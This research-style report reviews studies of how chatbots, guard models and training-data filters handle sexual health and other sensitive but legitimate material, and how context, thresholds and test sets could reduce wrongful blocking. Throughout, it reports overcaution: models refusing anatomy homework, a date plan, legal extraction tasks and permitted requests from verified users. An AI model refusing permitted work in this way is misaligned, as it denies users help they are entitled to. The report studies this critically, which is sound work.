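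Only 82% of the unrestricted ChatGPT's answers to general sexual health questions were correct, and only 39% of its answers about the clinic itself, such as its opening hours, were. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to about 14,000 questions in Nepali from more than 9,000 people. Experts rated only 35.1% of the answers as accurate, adequate and free of major problems with usability or safety. The study used GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Despite its large sample, the study does not show how often the chatbot refused to answer, because it measured only the quality of the answers.

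In other studies, chatbots discussed explicit topics when the medical purpose was clear. *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* describes prompts about sex after prostate cancer treatment, written from the viewpoint of a man who has sex with men. All four chatbots answered, and their replies covered same-sex practices and self-care. The researchers used only one invented patient, so a blunter question or one without the medical history might have had a different result.

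Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, gave four models 20 requests for romantic or sexual role-play, eight educational questions and four unrelated ones. The role-play results varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including one to plan a romantic date. In response to one mildly suggestive request, Claude refused flatly, GPT-4o refused politely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 both described sexual activity.

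Lai argues that such differences create unpredictable barriers for sex educators and romance writers. The evidence is stronger for the writers, because the scores cover only role-play. Eight educational questions are too few to estimate a refusal rate, since even a model that answered all eight could have a true refusal rate of about 30%. The sample question was also an easy one, a request for facts about safe sex with a stated educational purpose, whereas a teenager might ask the same thing in slang and give no reason.

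For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen found the chatbots useful. Six had concerns about bias, including the possibility that chatbots would censor information in some states. These concerns were about what might happen, and the researchers didn't count actual refusals. They recruited only people who had used chatbots for this purpose, so anyone who had given up after an early refusal was less likely to take part.

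### Homework questions on a child's account

A chatbot may be more cautious with children than with adults. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested ChatGPT on an account set up for a child with parental controls on. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write prompts in seven risk areas, including pornography and health advice, and revised each prompt for up to 15 rounds. Adults then entered selected prompts in the child's account and watched a linked parent's inbox for alerts.

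ChatGPT often refused harmless educational questions close to risky topics, such as anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and advice on how to avoid being hacked. Over-blocking was worst when a prompt contained keywords from a risk area, even if its educational purpose was obvious. Refusing the analysis that quoted slurs is another case of a system confusing mentioning a word with using it.

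Here ChatGPT had the account's age setting, which a text-only classifier wouldn't have. But a child's age doesn't show why the child is asking about anatomy. The setting may have made matters worse if it led the system to apply stricter rules to the same keywords.

The controls also missed some unsuitable material. ChatGPT occasionally gave health advice that the researchers considered unsuitable for a child without a warning, and some sexual content got through when it avoided explicit terms. Older versions let through more. Simply loosening the controls to allow anatomy homework might also let through more of this material.

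Parents received some alerts about physical harm, pornography and health questions, but none when ChatGPT refused a harmless homework question. A parent who would have allowed the question therefore had no reason to change the settings. The child would at least see the refusal, and could rephrase the question or ask a teacher.

Ersoz and colleagues describe over-blocking as common, but they chose prompts close to sensitive topics, so their results don't show how often it affects ordinary homework. No real children took part, and a real child might spell badly, change the subject or ask again in ways the prompts didn't reproduce. The researchers used a version of ChatGPT as the main judge of the replies, although people checked some of its decisions.

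### Filters that remove text before training

When ChatGPT refuses an anatomy question, the underlying model may still contain the answer, but training-data filters can prevent a model from learning the answer.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary. Developers used the second, known as the Shutterstock list, to clean C4, a widely used collection of training text. The other two, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, are models trained to detect toxic or hateful language.

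A filter that uses the Shutterstock list removes any text containing a word on the list, regardless of context. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that "sex" was one of the five words on the list that matched most often. The filter would therefore remove a clinic's leaflet for containing the phrase "safe sex".

The guard models are more sophisticated than the Shutterstock list, but two of them agreed with it fairly often. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

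| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |

MD-Judge agreed with a list of sexual words more than it agreed with Llama Guard, another guard model. This suggests that sexual vocabulary strongly influences its decisions, although some sentences with those words probably did break its rules. The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guard models, partly because their policies differ. Among the sentences that passed all four filters, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters look for.

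Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. These percentages are shares of the flagged text, so they aren't false-positive rates. They are probably higher than they would be for a random sample, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

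The students' judgements weren't a fully reliable standard either. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their agreement was only 0.46 after correcting for chance. Advertisements for sex work were especially hard to judge. In their notes, the students cited the objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove some of these ads and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep others.

Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence, with 76 examples. One sentence described how doctors scrape off a little rough skin to examine the inside of a wart. Dolma's classifier flagged it, while the other three filters let it through. Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified it as safe, but Qwen3Guard rated it "controversial", its middle category, under unethical acts. One student wrote that removing it would take health information away from people with the condition.

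All four filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which the students had noted as a possible invitation to use drugs. A developer who relied on Dolma's classifier to remove harmful health content would therefore have lost the medical explanation and kept the drug advertisement. The classifier was trained to detect toxic comments, so there was little reason to expect it to recognise an advertisement.

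Other filters select for quality and can remove much more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each and measured what share of mentions of named people each filter removed. The slur list and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. The Shutterstock list removed 1.6% to 4.2%. A quality filter that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, and one that favoured pages popular on Reddit removed 33% to 45%.

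The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful, and the Reddit filter kept 69%. A quality filter might be more likely than a toxicity classifier to remove a chatty leaflet or a patient's forum post, because neither reads like an encyclopedia. The study didn't measure health text separately, so this is a guess.

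Which sentences are removed also depends on the toxicity classifier a developer chooses. Profanity-check, a classifier that developers have used to clean training data, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

### Which groups lose text

Both studies looked at whether filters remove more text about some groups than others. In the 2026 audit, the Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than sentences about men.

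| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't mean that the Shutterstock list removes three-quarters of all text about transgender people. For the word list, they mainly show that sexual vocabulary was often the reason a filter flagged a sentence about a transgender person. The slur list had the reverse pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people.

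Sentences about Central Americans had the most extreme rates. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The first three rates may be close to 100% because many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as pornographic or escort sites, rather than because the systems react to the nationality itself.

A higher flag rate for one group doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because the web may contain more pornography about some groups than others. To compare error rates, the researchers would need human judgements of enough flagged sentences about each group, and they had only 500 sentences and two annotators.

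The 2025 study gives a better idea of the overall loss because it started with unfiltered text. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities with origins there, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The developers probably intended some of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor. The quality filters, by contrast, removed more mentions of men.

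Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, which excludes almost every patient who has written about their own illness. Still, information about gynaecology or transgender health care often mentions the group it concerns alongside sexual vocabulary. A filter based on that vocabulary could remove much of this information even if nobody chose to exclude the topic.

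### Why nobody can appeal

When Instagram removed the video about nausea drugs in pregnancy, its author knew, appealed, and eventually got the post back. A clinic normally gets no notice when a filter removes its leaflet from a training set, and it sees nothing wrong because the leaflet is still on its website.

The clinic usually can't check either. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers didn't release the code needed to reproduce their filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't mention how the developers filtered harmful content. In its report on Gemma, Google said only that it used heuristics and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text. C4's developers, by contrast, released filtered and unfiltered versions that outsiders can compare.

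Even if the clinic found the error and the developer acknowledged it, restoring the leaflet to the dataset wouldn't change a model that had already finished training. The developer would have to train that model further or wait for the next one. By then, the filter might have changed, and the leaflet could pass or fail for a different reason.

Removing one leaflet on condom use from the training data probably does little harm, because many other pages explain the same thing. The harm is greater when a filter wrongly removes most pages about a topic, especially a rare condition or a subject with few sources in a particular language. A user who gets a vague answer can't tell whether the filter removed the information, the web never contained much of it, or the model failed to learn it.

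Filtering can also weaken the tools that might catch such mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier research in which removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A model that has seen little abuse, pornography or drug talk may therefore be worse at telling them from counter-speech, sex education or harm reduction. Using that model to filter the next training set could repeat the mistakes.

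## Giving the classifier context beyond the text

In context-conditioned moderation, a classifier also receives facts from outside the text, such as the site, the audience or the user's role. For the condom passage, the name of the clinic that published it would often be enough to classify it correctly. Truthful context can't raise the lowest achievable error rate, but some context is false, and a model may fail to use true context or shift its prediction in the wrong direction.

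The main kinds of context, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake, are the user's own statement, the surrounding page or conversation, the record of the account or publisher, the deploying company's description of its service, and a verified identity or institution. The kinds that are harder to fake are usually also harder to collect, and fewer people can supply them.

### How much context can change a judgement

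*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests how far context changes people's views on whether a chatbot can safely answer a risky question. It uses 450 harmful-looking queries from an existing benchmark and gives each one two contexts, one meant to make an answer safe and the other unsafe. The contexts cover facts such as who is asking and why, following Contextual Integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For the condom passage, a safe context might describe a clinic's chatbot answering an adult patient.

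The result was 900 items. About 21 crowd workers judged each one, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001). The p-value doesn't show how large the effect was, because with almost 19,000 judgements even a small effect could produce it. Sun and colleagues describe the effect as substantial.

A model that saw only the query would be wrong about one item in a pair whenever the context changed the majority's verdict. If the verdict changed in all 450 pairs, the model could agree with people on only half of the items. The verdict didn't change in every pair, partly because the benchmark labels the category of child-related crimes unsafe in any context, according to the code repository posted by BriansIDP.

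Seven models judged the same items with the context included:

| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

GPT-4o's score is equivalent to disagreeing with people on 200 of the 900 items, and Claude's to about 95. Sun and colleagues found that mismatches were most notable when commercial models judged queries in safe contexts. A purpose exception should apply in those cases, so the context didn't fully prevent over-refusal.

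All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The scores also show roughly the most that context could help, because the researchers wrote each context to decide the case and the models could treat it as true. A real post might come with only an incomplete profile and the name of an unfamiliar publisher.

Later models also have trouble when a situation changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested whether 12 models would abandon a normally safe action after new information made it harmful. The models stuck with the original action 17.4 percentage points more often in safety tasks than in commonsense tasks. In many of the failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences, so supplying the deciding fact is not always enough.

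### The user's own statement

A user's own statement, such as "I'm a school nurse and I need this for a lesson", reveals the purpose more directly than any other context. It adds almost no overhead and requires no stored records. It works less well for people who don't realise that a reason would help or would rather not give one, such as a teenager using a shared computer. The statement can also be false, and the system usually can't check it.

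Some models seem to treat a stated role as a warning sign. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defended computer networks. Some prompts mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others.

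Only about 140 of the prompts mentioned authorisation, and those may have involved riskier tasks. The researchers therefore rephrased refused prompts to remove the mention of authorisation, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, although some refused prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt even unchanged.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) reports a similar effect from adding a role to otherwise identical prompts. The researchers gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts on topics such as violence and sex. When the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel for a supreme court, refusals typically rose 2- to 20-fold. The exception was Qwen 3, which refused only 21 prompts without the claim and changed little with it.

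The researchers then asked the models to extract information from real Swiss court judgments. With the supreme court role, Llama 3.1's refusal rate for English text rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the role, so the effect on ordinary legal work depended heavily on the model. Kucherenko and colleagues expect similar problems in medicine but didn't test for them. A developer who plans to ask users for their role should first check whether stating it makes the model more or less likely to help.

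A request can also state its own purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 115 tasks, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. They kept the subject and level of detail as similar as possible across versions, so that a change in the answer would mainly reflect the purpose. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers 0.

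On the ambiguous versions, 20 models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. The models also behaved inconsistently when the researchers paraphrased these prompts without changing the meaning. Some models with similar average safety differed in how often they were safe on all three versions of a task, so average safety can hide a failure to adjust to purpose.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that vague, high-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help were much less likely to be unsafe. For safe completion, this means that removing detail from an answer may make it less useful without making it safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all the answers, including its own, and the benchmark's seven areas of harm don't include sexual content or self-harm.

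### Judging an answer against the person who receives it

Context can also show that a normally harmless answer is unsuitable for a particular reader. In *MedRiskEval*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that medical models need testing from the viewpoints of patients, clinicians and general users. Their patient test has 466 prompts in five areas, including dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, another model filtered them, and people reviewed those that remained.

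An earlier version of the work, *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (2025), reports results for small models on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a strict refusal, 2 allows warnings and limited help, and 3 or higher means the answer breaks the policy.

| Model | Patient prompts | Clinician prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 1.57 |
| Med42, a medical version of Llama 3 | 2.0 | 1.82 |

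The medical version had a lower harmfulness score on the patients' prompts but a higher one on the clinicians'. A developer who tested with only one group's prompts could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether medical training had made the model safer.

These results don't show whether a model adapts to the user's role, because the two groups' prompts covered different topics. A typical patient prompt asks whether to stop taking insulin when blood sugar is low, while the clinicians' prompts ask for help with breaches of medical ethics. A better test would have patients and clinicians ask the same question about a maximum dose. Under the patient policy, models must avoid suggesting dosages, but a clinician may need one.

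In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues judged how safe the same answer was for different people. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat slightly less and exercise more may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated health and financial advice. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, illness and social support. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both with and without the user's profile.

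Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users and between 5 and 6 for users with low vulnerability. An evaluator who imagines an average user would therefore miss most of the risk to the vulnerable group.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the score without a profile. Choosing different facts would probably not have helped much. On health topics, the five facts users said they would be most likely to share and the five that professionals considered most relevant had an average of 4.5 in common.

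The main weakness is that nobody checked o3's ratings against experts' judgements. A model that reads a profile full of hardship may lower its rating for almost any answer. Other automated judges seem to make the opposite mistake. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), a paper on a related benchmark, found that common safety judges missed many unsafe cases when they had to take a user's profile into account.

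Using user profiles to apply purpose exceptions also raises a privacy problem. An eating disorder charity's leaflet may qualify as health education but still be a poor choice for a particular reader. A rule could permit the leaflet on the site in general but let a chatbot with access to the reader's recent treatment history answer differently. The chatbot would then need highly sensitive health information about the reader.

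### The surrounding page or conversation

A longer extract often shows what a passage is for. If the condom instructions come between a heading about chlamydia and a list of clinic opening times, they are probably advice. A whole page takes more work to fake than a one-line statement, but the publisher still controls everything on it. YouTube uses this kind of context when it considers a video's title and description in applying its exception.

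A classifier that also reads the surrounding text takes more time and money to run. In a conversation, it has to read messages from people whose posts nobody is checking. The surrounding text is little help to a person who posts two sentences with no introduction, or to a charity whose advice circulates mostly as short extracts.

The page can also explain words that a model doesn't know. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 194 English prompts whose labels depended on slang or events that had appeared after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the models' F1 scores by an average of 0.06.

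Explanations of regional terms in four other languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models had already learned the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. A short glossary might therefore be an easy way to improve classification on a harm reduction forum with its own slang, though it wouldn't reveal a writer's purpose.

### The account or publisher record

A platform may know that an account belongs to a clinic and has posted health advice for six years. That suggests the purpose of a new post, even if the post is two sentences long. A long record takes time to build, so it is harder to fake than a page, but it is weaker evidence of any single post's purpose. For example, a sex educator who also writes erotica may publish both under one name.

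To use an account's record, the platform has to store it and link it to each decision, which means profiling its users. New accounts have no record, and neither do people who post anonymously because their subject is abortion, drug use or their own illness. Past mistakes can also affect later decisions. If a classifier wrongly removed three of a clinic's posts, a system that counts removals would be more likely to remove the fourth.

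A record is useful only if it reaches the model. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source systems that connect AI agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user was allowed to do. One kept such an identifier for other purposes but dropped it before sending the message to the model.

Some rules, such as the UK's exemption for recognised news publishers, replace the record with a list of trusted publishers. These lists favour institutions, since a hospital has staff who can apply for a place and a patient who writes a blog usually doesn't. In the invented example with 1,000 passages, using the publisher's identity reduced total errors but blocked five more exempt descriptions, all from publishers that weren't clinics.

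A platform can avoid that result by using the list only to permit material. The text-only rule in the example blocked 30 exempt passages that read like erotica. Suppose 12 of them came from schools on a trusted list, and those schools published no restricted passages of this kind. The platform could clear those 12 and leave every other decision unchanged. Unlisted publishers would be no worse off than before, though they would still face blocks that the schools avoid.

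### The deploying company's description of its service

Many companies build products on another developer's language model. They can describe their service in instructions that the model reads before each conversation, for instance by saying that the service answers sexual health questions for adults. One paragraph can cover every user, without the company having to collect information about each one. A company also risks more by giving a false description than an anonymous user does, because it could lose its account and usually a contract.

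The description shows the purpose of the service but not each user's purpose. An adult on a sexual health service can still ask for erotica. This kind of context doesn't help people who use a general-purpose chatbot, and a company that describes its service too narrowly may exclude legitimate questions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A developer can therefore make the model stricter or more permissive, but only within OpenAI's limits.

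The October 2025 version also contained purpose exceptions. It prohibited models from producing erotica or extreme gore, except in contexts such as science, history, news and creative work where the material is appropriate. A separate provision generally allowed a model to translate, summarise or classify sensitive text the user supplied. A nurse could therefore ask for a translation of the condom leaflet without relying on the first exception. The second provision depended on what the user asked the model to do, which the model can usually see in the conversation.

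OpenAI revises the document regularly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers and questions based on false premises, among other changes. Models may not always follow the document's rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models do so.

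Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives deploying companies a similar role. They can change Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and they can tell Claude to give more weight to what users say about their occupation. The constitution gives the example of allowing extra latitude to a user who asks about maximum medication doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor.

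Claude usually can't verify such claims, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. This resembles the calculation behind the minimum error rate, except that Anthropic also weighs how much harm or benefit each response would cause. The company's description can change the answer by changing who is likely to be asking, since the people who use a hospital's internal tool differ greatly from the general public.

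Models don't always follow the description, however. Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 models a standard safety policy and two altered versions. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other prohibited even neutral information about sensitive topics. On the multilingual prompts, the models should have changed more than 15% of their labels to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

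Removing the standard policy made almost no difference to accuracy. The models had apparently been relying on what they learned in training, which happened to match the policy. A developer could therefore write a careful exception for sexual health, get good results on ordinary tests and never notice that the exception had no effect. To check for this, the developer should also test a policy that requires the opposite answer.

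The models could usually follow unusual rules on neutral subjects, and most correctly labelled every example under a policy that prohibited only ball sports. They did worse when a policy conflicted with their existing standard of what is safe. Alloula and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the same definitions but asking for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The models then became more than twice as likely to make the changes that the altered policies required. This would be easy to try with a policy-conditioned classifier that keeps blocking condom advice.

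### A verified identity or institution

The context that is hardest to fake comes from a check by someone outside the conversation. A hospital can confirm that an account belongs to a nurse, or an identity service can confirm that a reader is an adult. These checks establish a role or an age, but the purpose still has to come from another source, because a nurse can read erotica and a novelist may need medical facts.

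Siu and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, act correctly on verified facts. They used 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contained the same request to an AI agent, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. The cases differed in a fact that the system supplied, such as whether a verified colleague had written the document containing the request. The models had to get both cases right.

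Without the verified facts, the models handled both requests in a pair correctly only 5.8% of the time, and only by chance, since the two inputs were identical. With the facts, they did so in 49% of pairs. Most of the remaining failures were over-cautious, as the models still failed to complete 37% of the permitted requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. Even a perfect automatic block on forbidden actions would have raised the success rate only to 63%, because a block can't make a model complete a permitted request.

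The results came from a fictional consulting firm, and a fictional hospital showed a similar pattern. They concern permission to act, not purpose exceptions. But a model that refuses a verified manager because a file contains staff records might make the same mistake with a verified nurse whose question mentions sex.

AI developers use verification mostly where a wrong answer could cause serious harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special-access programme that would give vetted life-science customers a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Anthropic's protections against biological and chemical weapons, introduced in May 2025, also allowed exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate scientific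 uses.

Developers can also limit a classifier to vetted users. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse.

These programmes suit fields where most legitimate users belong to an institution or have a professional record. They are harder to join for an independent researcher, a student or someone in a country whose documents the checking service doesn't accept. An institution can apply once for hundreds of employees, while an individual has to apply alone.

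Verification also puts privacy at risk. A service that asks for identification before it answers questions about abortion or drug use creates a record that could expose the reader later. The service can reduce this risk by having another organisation confirm only the necessary fact, such as that the reader is over 16, without passing on a name. But somebody still has to see the original document, and people who don't trust the arrangement may not ask their question.

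For most health information, verified professional status would be the wrong test. The clinic wrote its condom leaflet for people with no medical training, so an exception only for verified nurses would exclude almost all of its intended readers. Someone who falsely claimed to be a nurse would learn only how to use a condom, which would do little harm. Anthropic's constitution says that some requests are worth answering even if most people sending them have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

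## Setting thresholds, testing on exempt material and reviewing decisions

The right threshold for a classifier depends on how much harm a wrong block does compared with a miss. Suppose a text has probability *p* of breaking the rule. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times C_block, the cost of a wrong block. Allowing it has an expected cost of *p* times C_miss, the cost of letting restricted material through. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

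$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

In the invented example of 1,000 passages, each bare description had a 40% chance of being non-exempt. If a miss is four times as harmful as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the system should block the description. If a wrong block is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the system should leave the description up, even though the classifier's estimate is the same.

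The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong block is relative to a miss, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the harm of an infection or of a child's exposure to erotica. A designer can also work out the ratio implied by a threshold already in use. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.5 makes sense only if the two are equally bad.

The ratio can differ between kinds of text. Blocking condom advice probably does more harm than blocking a joke about condoms, so a system that labels health instruction separately could use a higher threshold for it.

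The formula requires a true probability, and a vendor's score may not be one. A developer can check by collecting texts that scored about 0.4 and asking people who know the context to judge them. If only 15% broke the rule, the score overstates the risk. This can easily happen if the developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of leaflets and erotic stories but runs it on a health forum, where erotica is rare. A severity score like the one AWS uses doesn't fit the formula because it doesn't measure probability.

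### Why exempt material needs its own test set

Suppose a platform checks a million items with a classifier that looks accurate:

| | Items | Share blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Exempt | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Other permitted | 940,000 | 0.1% | 940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 19,940 |

The classifier wrongly blocks 10,940 of the 990,000 permitted items, a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But those items make up 55% of everything it blocks. Exempt items are 5% of the traffic but account for 91% of the wrong blocks.

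A developer who saw only the overall rate of 1.1% might try to improve the classifier on ordinary posts. Halving the error rate there would prevent 470 wrong blocks, while halving it on exempt material would prevent 5,000. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, so the developer has to test exempt material separately.

Meta's figures show a similar gap between the two ways of counting. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram was wrongly removed, but about one in ten removals was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", the share of removals that are correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In the invented example, precision is 45%.

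The 2026 report also says that Meta used language models to catch more nudity and sexual content on Facebook. The share of such content remaining fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Neither this drop nor the precision figures measure how often Meta wrongly removes health educators' posts.

Classifiers need testing after launch as well as before it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. A platform that reran its classifier on a fixed set of exempt items every day might notice such a bug before many users complained. It would also need to keep the items' labels fixed, since Meta attributes some apparent changes in the amount of violating content to new training for the reviewers who label its samples.

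### How many exempt items to test

For a random sample, the number of items needed to estimate a wrongful-block rate *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

A developer who expects a rate of 2% and wants to know it to within one percentage point needs 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 750, exempt items. At the 20% rate in the million-item example, the same margin would require about 6,100 items, while a margin of three points would require about 680.

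Finding 750 exempt items can be more work than testing them. If they make up 5% of traffic, a developer has to label about 15,000 random items to find them, or about 75,000 if they make up 1%. Searching for words such as "condom" is quicker but misses advice that uses other words. A developer can find most of the items by searching, then label a smaller random sample to see what the search missed.

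The formula also assumes that the items are independent. A set of 750 pages from one clinic's website mostly tests how the classifier handles that clinic's pages. To compare English with Yoruba, or formal advice with slang, the developer needs a large enough sample of each.

A small test can still rule out a very high error rate. If a classifier wrongly blocks none of 150 exempt items, the true rate is probably below 2%. If it blocks none of 20, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

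The sample must come from all exempt items, including those the classifier allowed. The developer should also run restricted texts on the same topics through the classifier at the same threshold, to see how many it misses.

### Actions milder than blocking

When neither blocking nor allowing a text is a good choice, a platform can add a warning label, require an age check, or ask a person to review the text. The calculation used to choose between blocking and allowing extends to these actions.

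Suppose a wrong block and a miss each cost 10. An age check costs 2 when it covers exempt material, because some adults will give up, and 3 when it covers restricted material, because some children will get past it. Review costs 1 in the reviewer's time, and the reviewer always gets the answer right. These are the expected costs for three texts:

| Chance that the text breaks the rule | Allow | Age check | Human review | Block |
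|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The platform should allow the first text, block the third and send the second, a bare description, to a reviewer. But review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can see something the classifier couldn't, such as the publisher or the rest of the page. A reviewer who sees only the description can do no better than guess that it is exempt. The expected loss is then 4 for the likely error plus 1 for the reviewer's time, and the age check becomes the best choice.

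Review also takes staff time. At one minute each, the 19,940 blocked items in the earlier example would take 332 hours to review. A platform without enough staff for this could review only the uncertain items, or only those labeled as health instruction.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under EU law, describes a case in its *Transparency Report* (2026) where an age limit was the right answer. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred. The reviewers concluded that Meta should restore the photo but show it only to adults, as its policy required, and Meta did so in March 2026.

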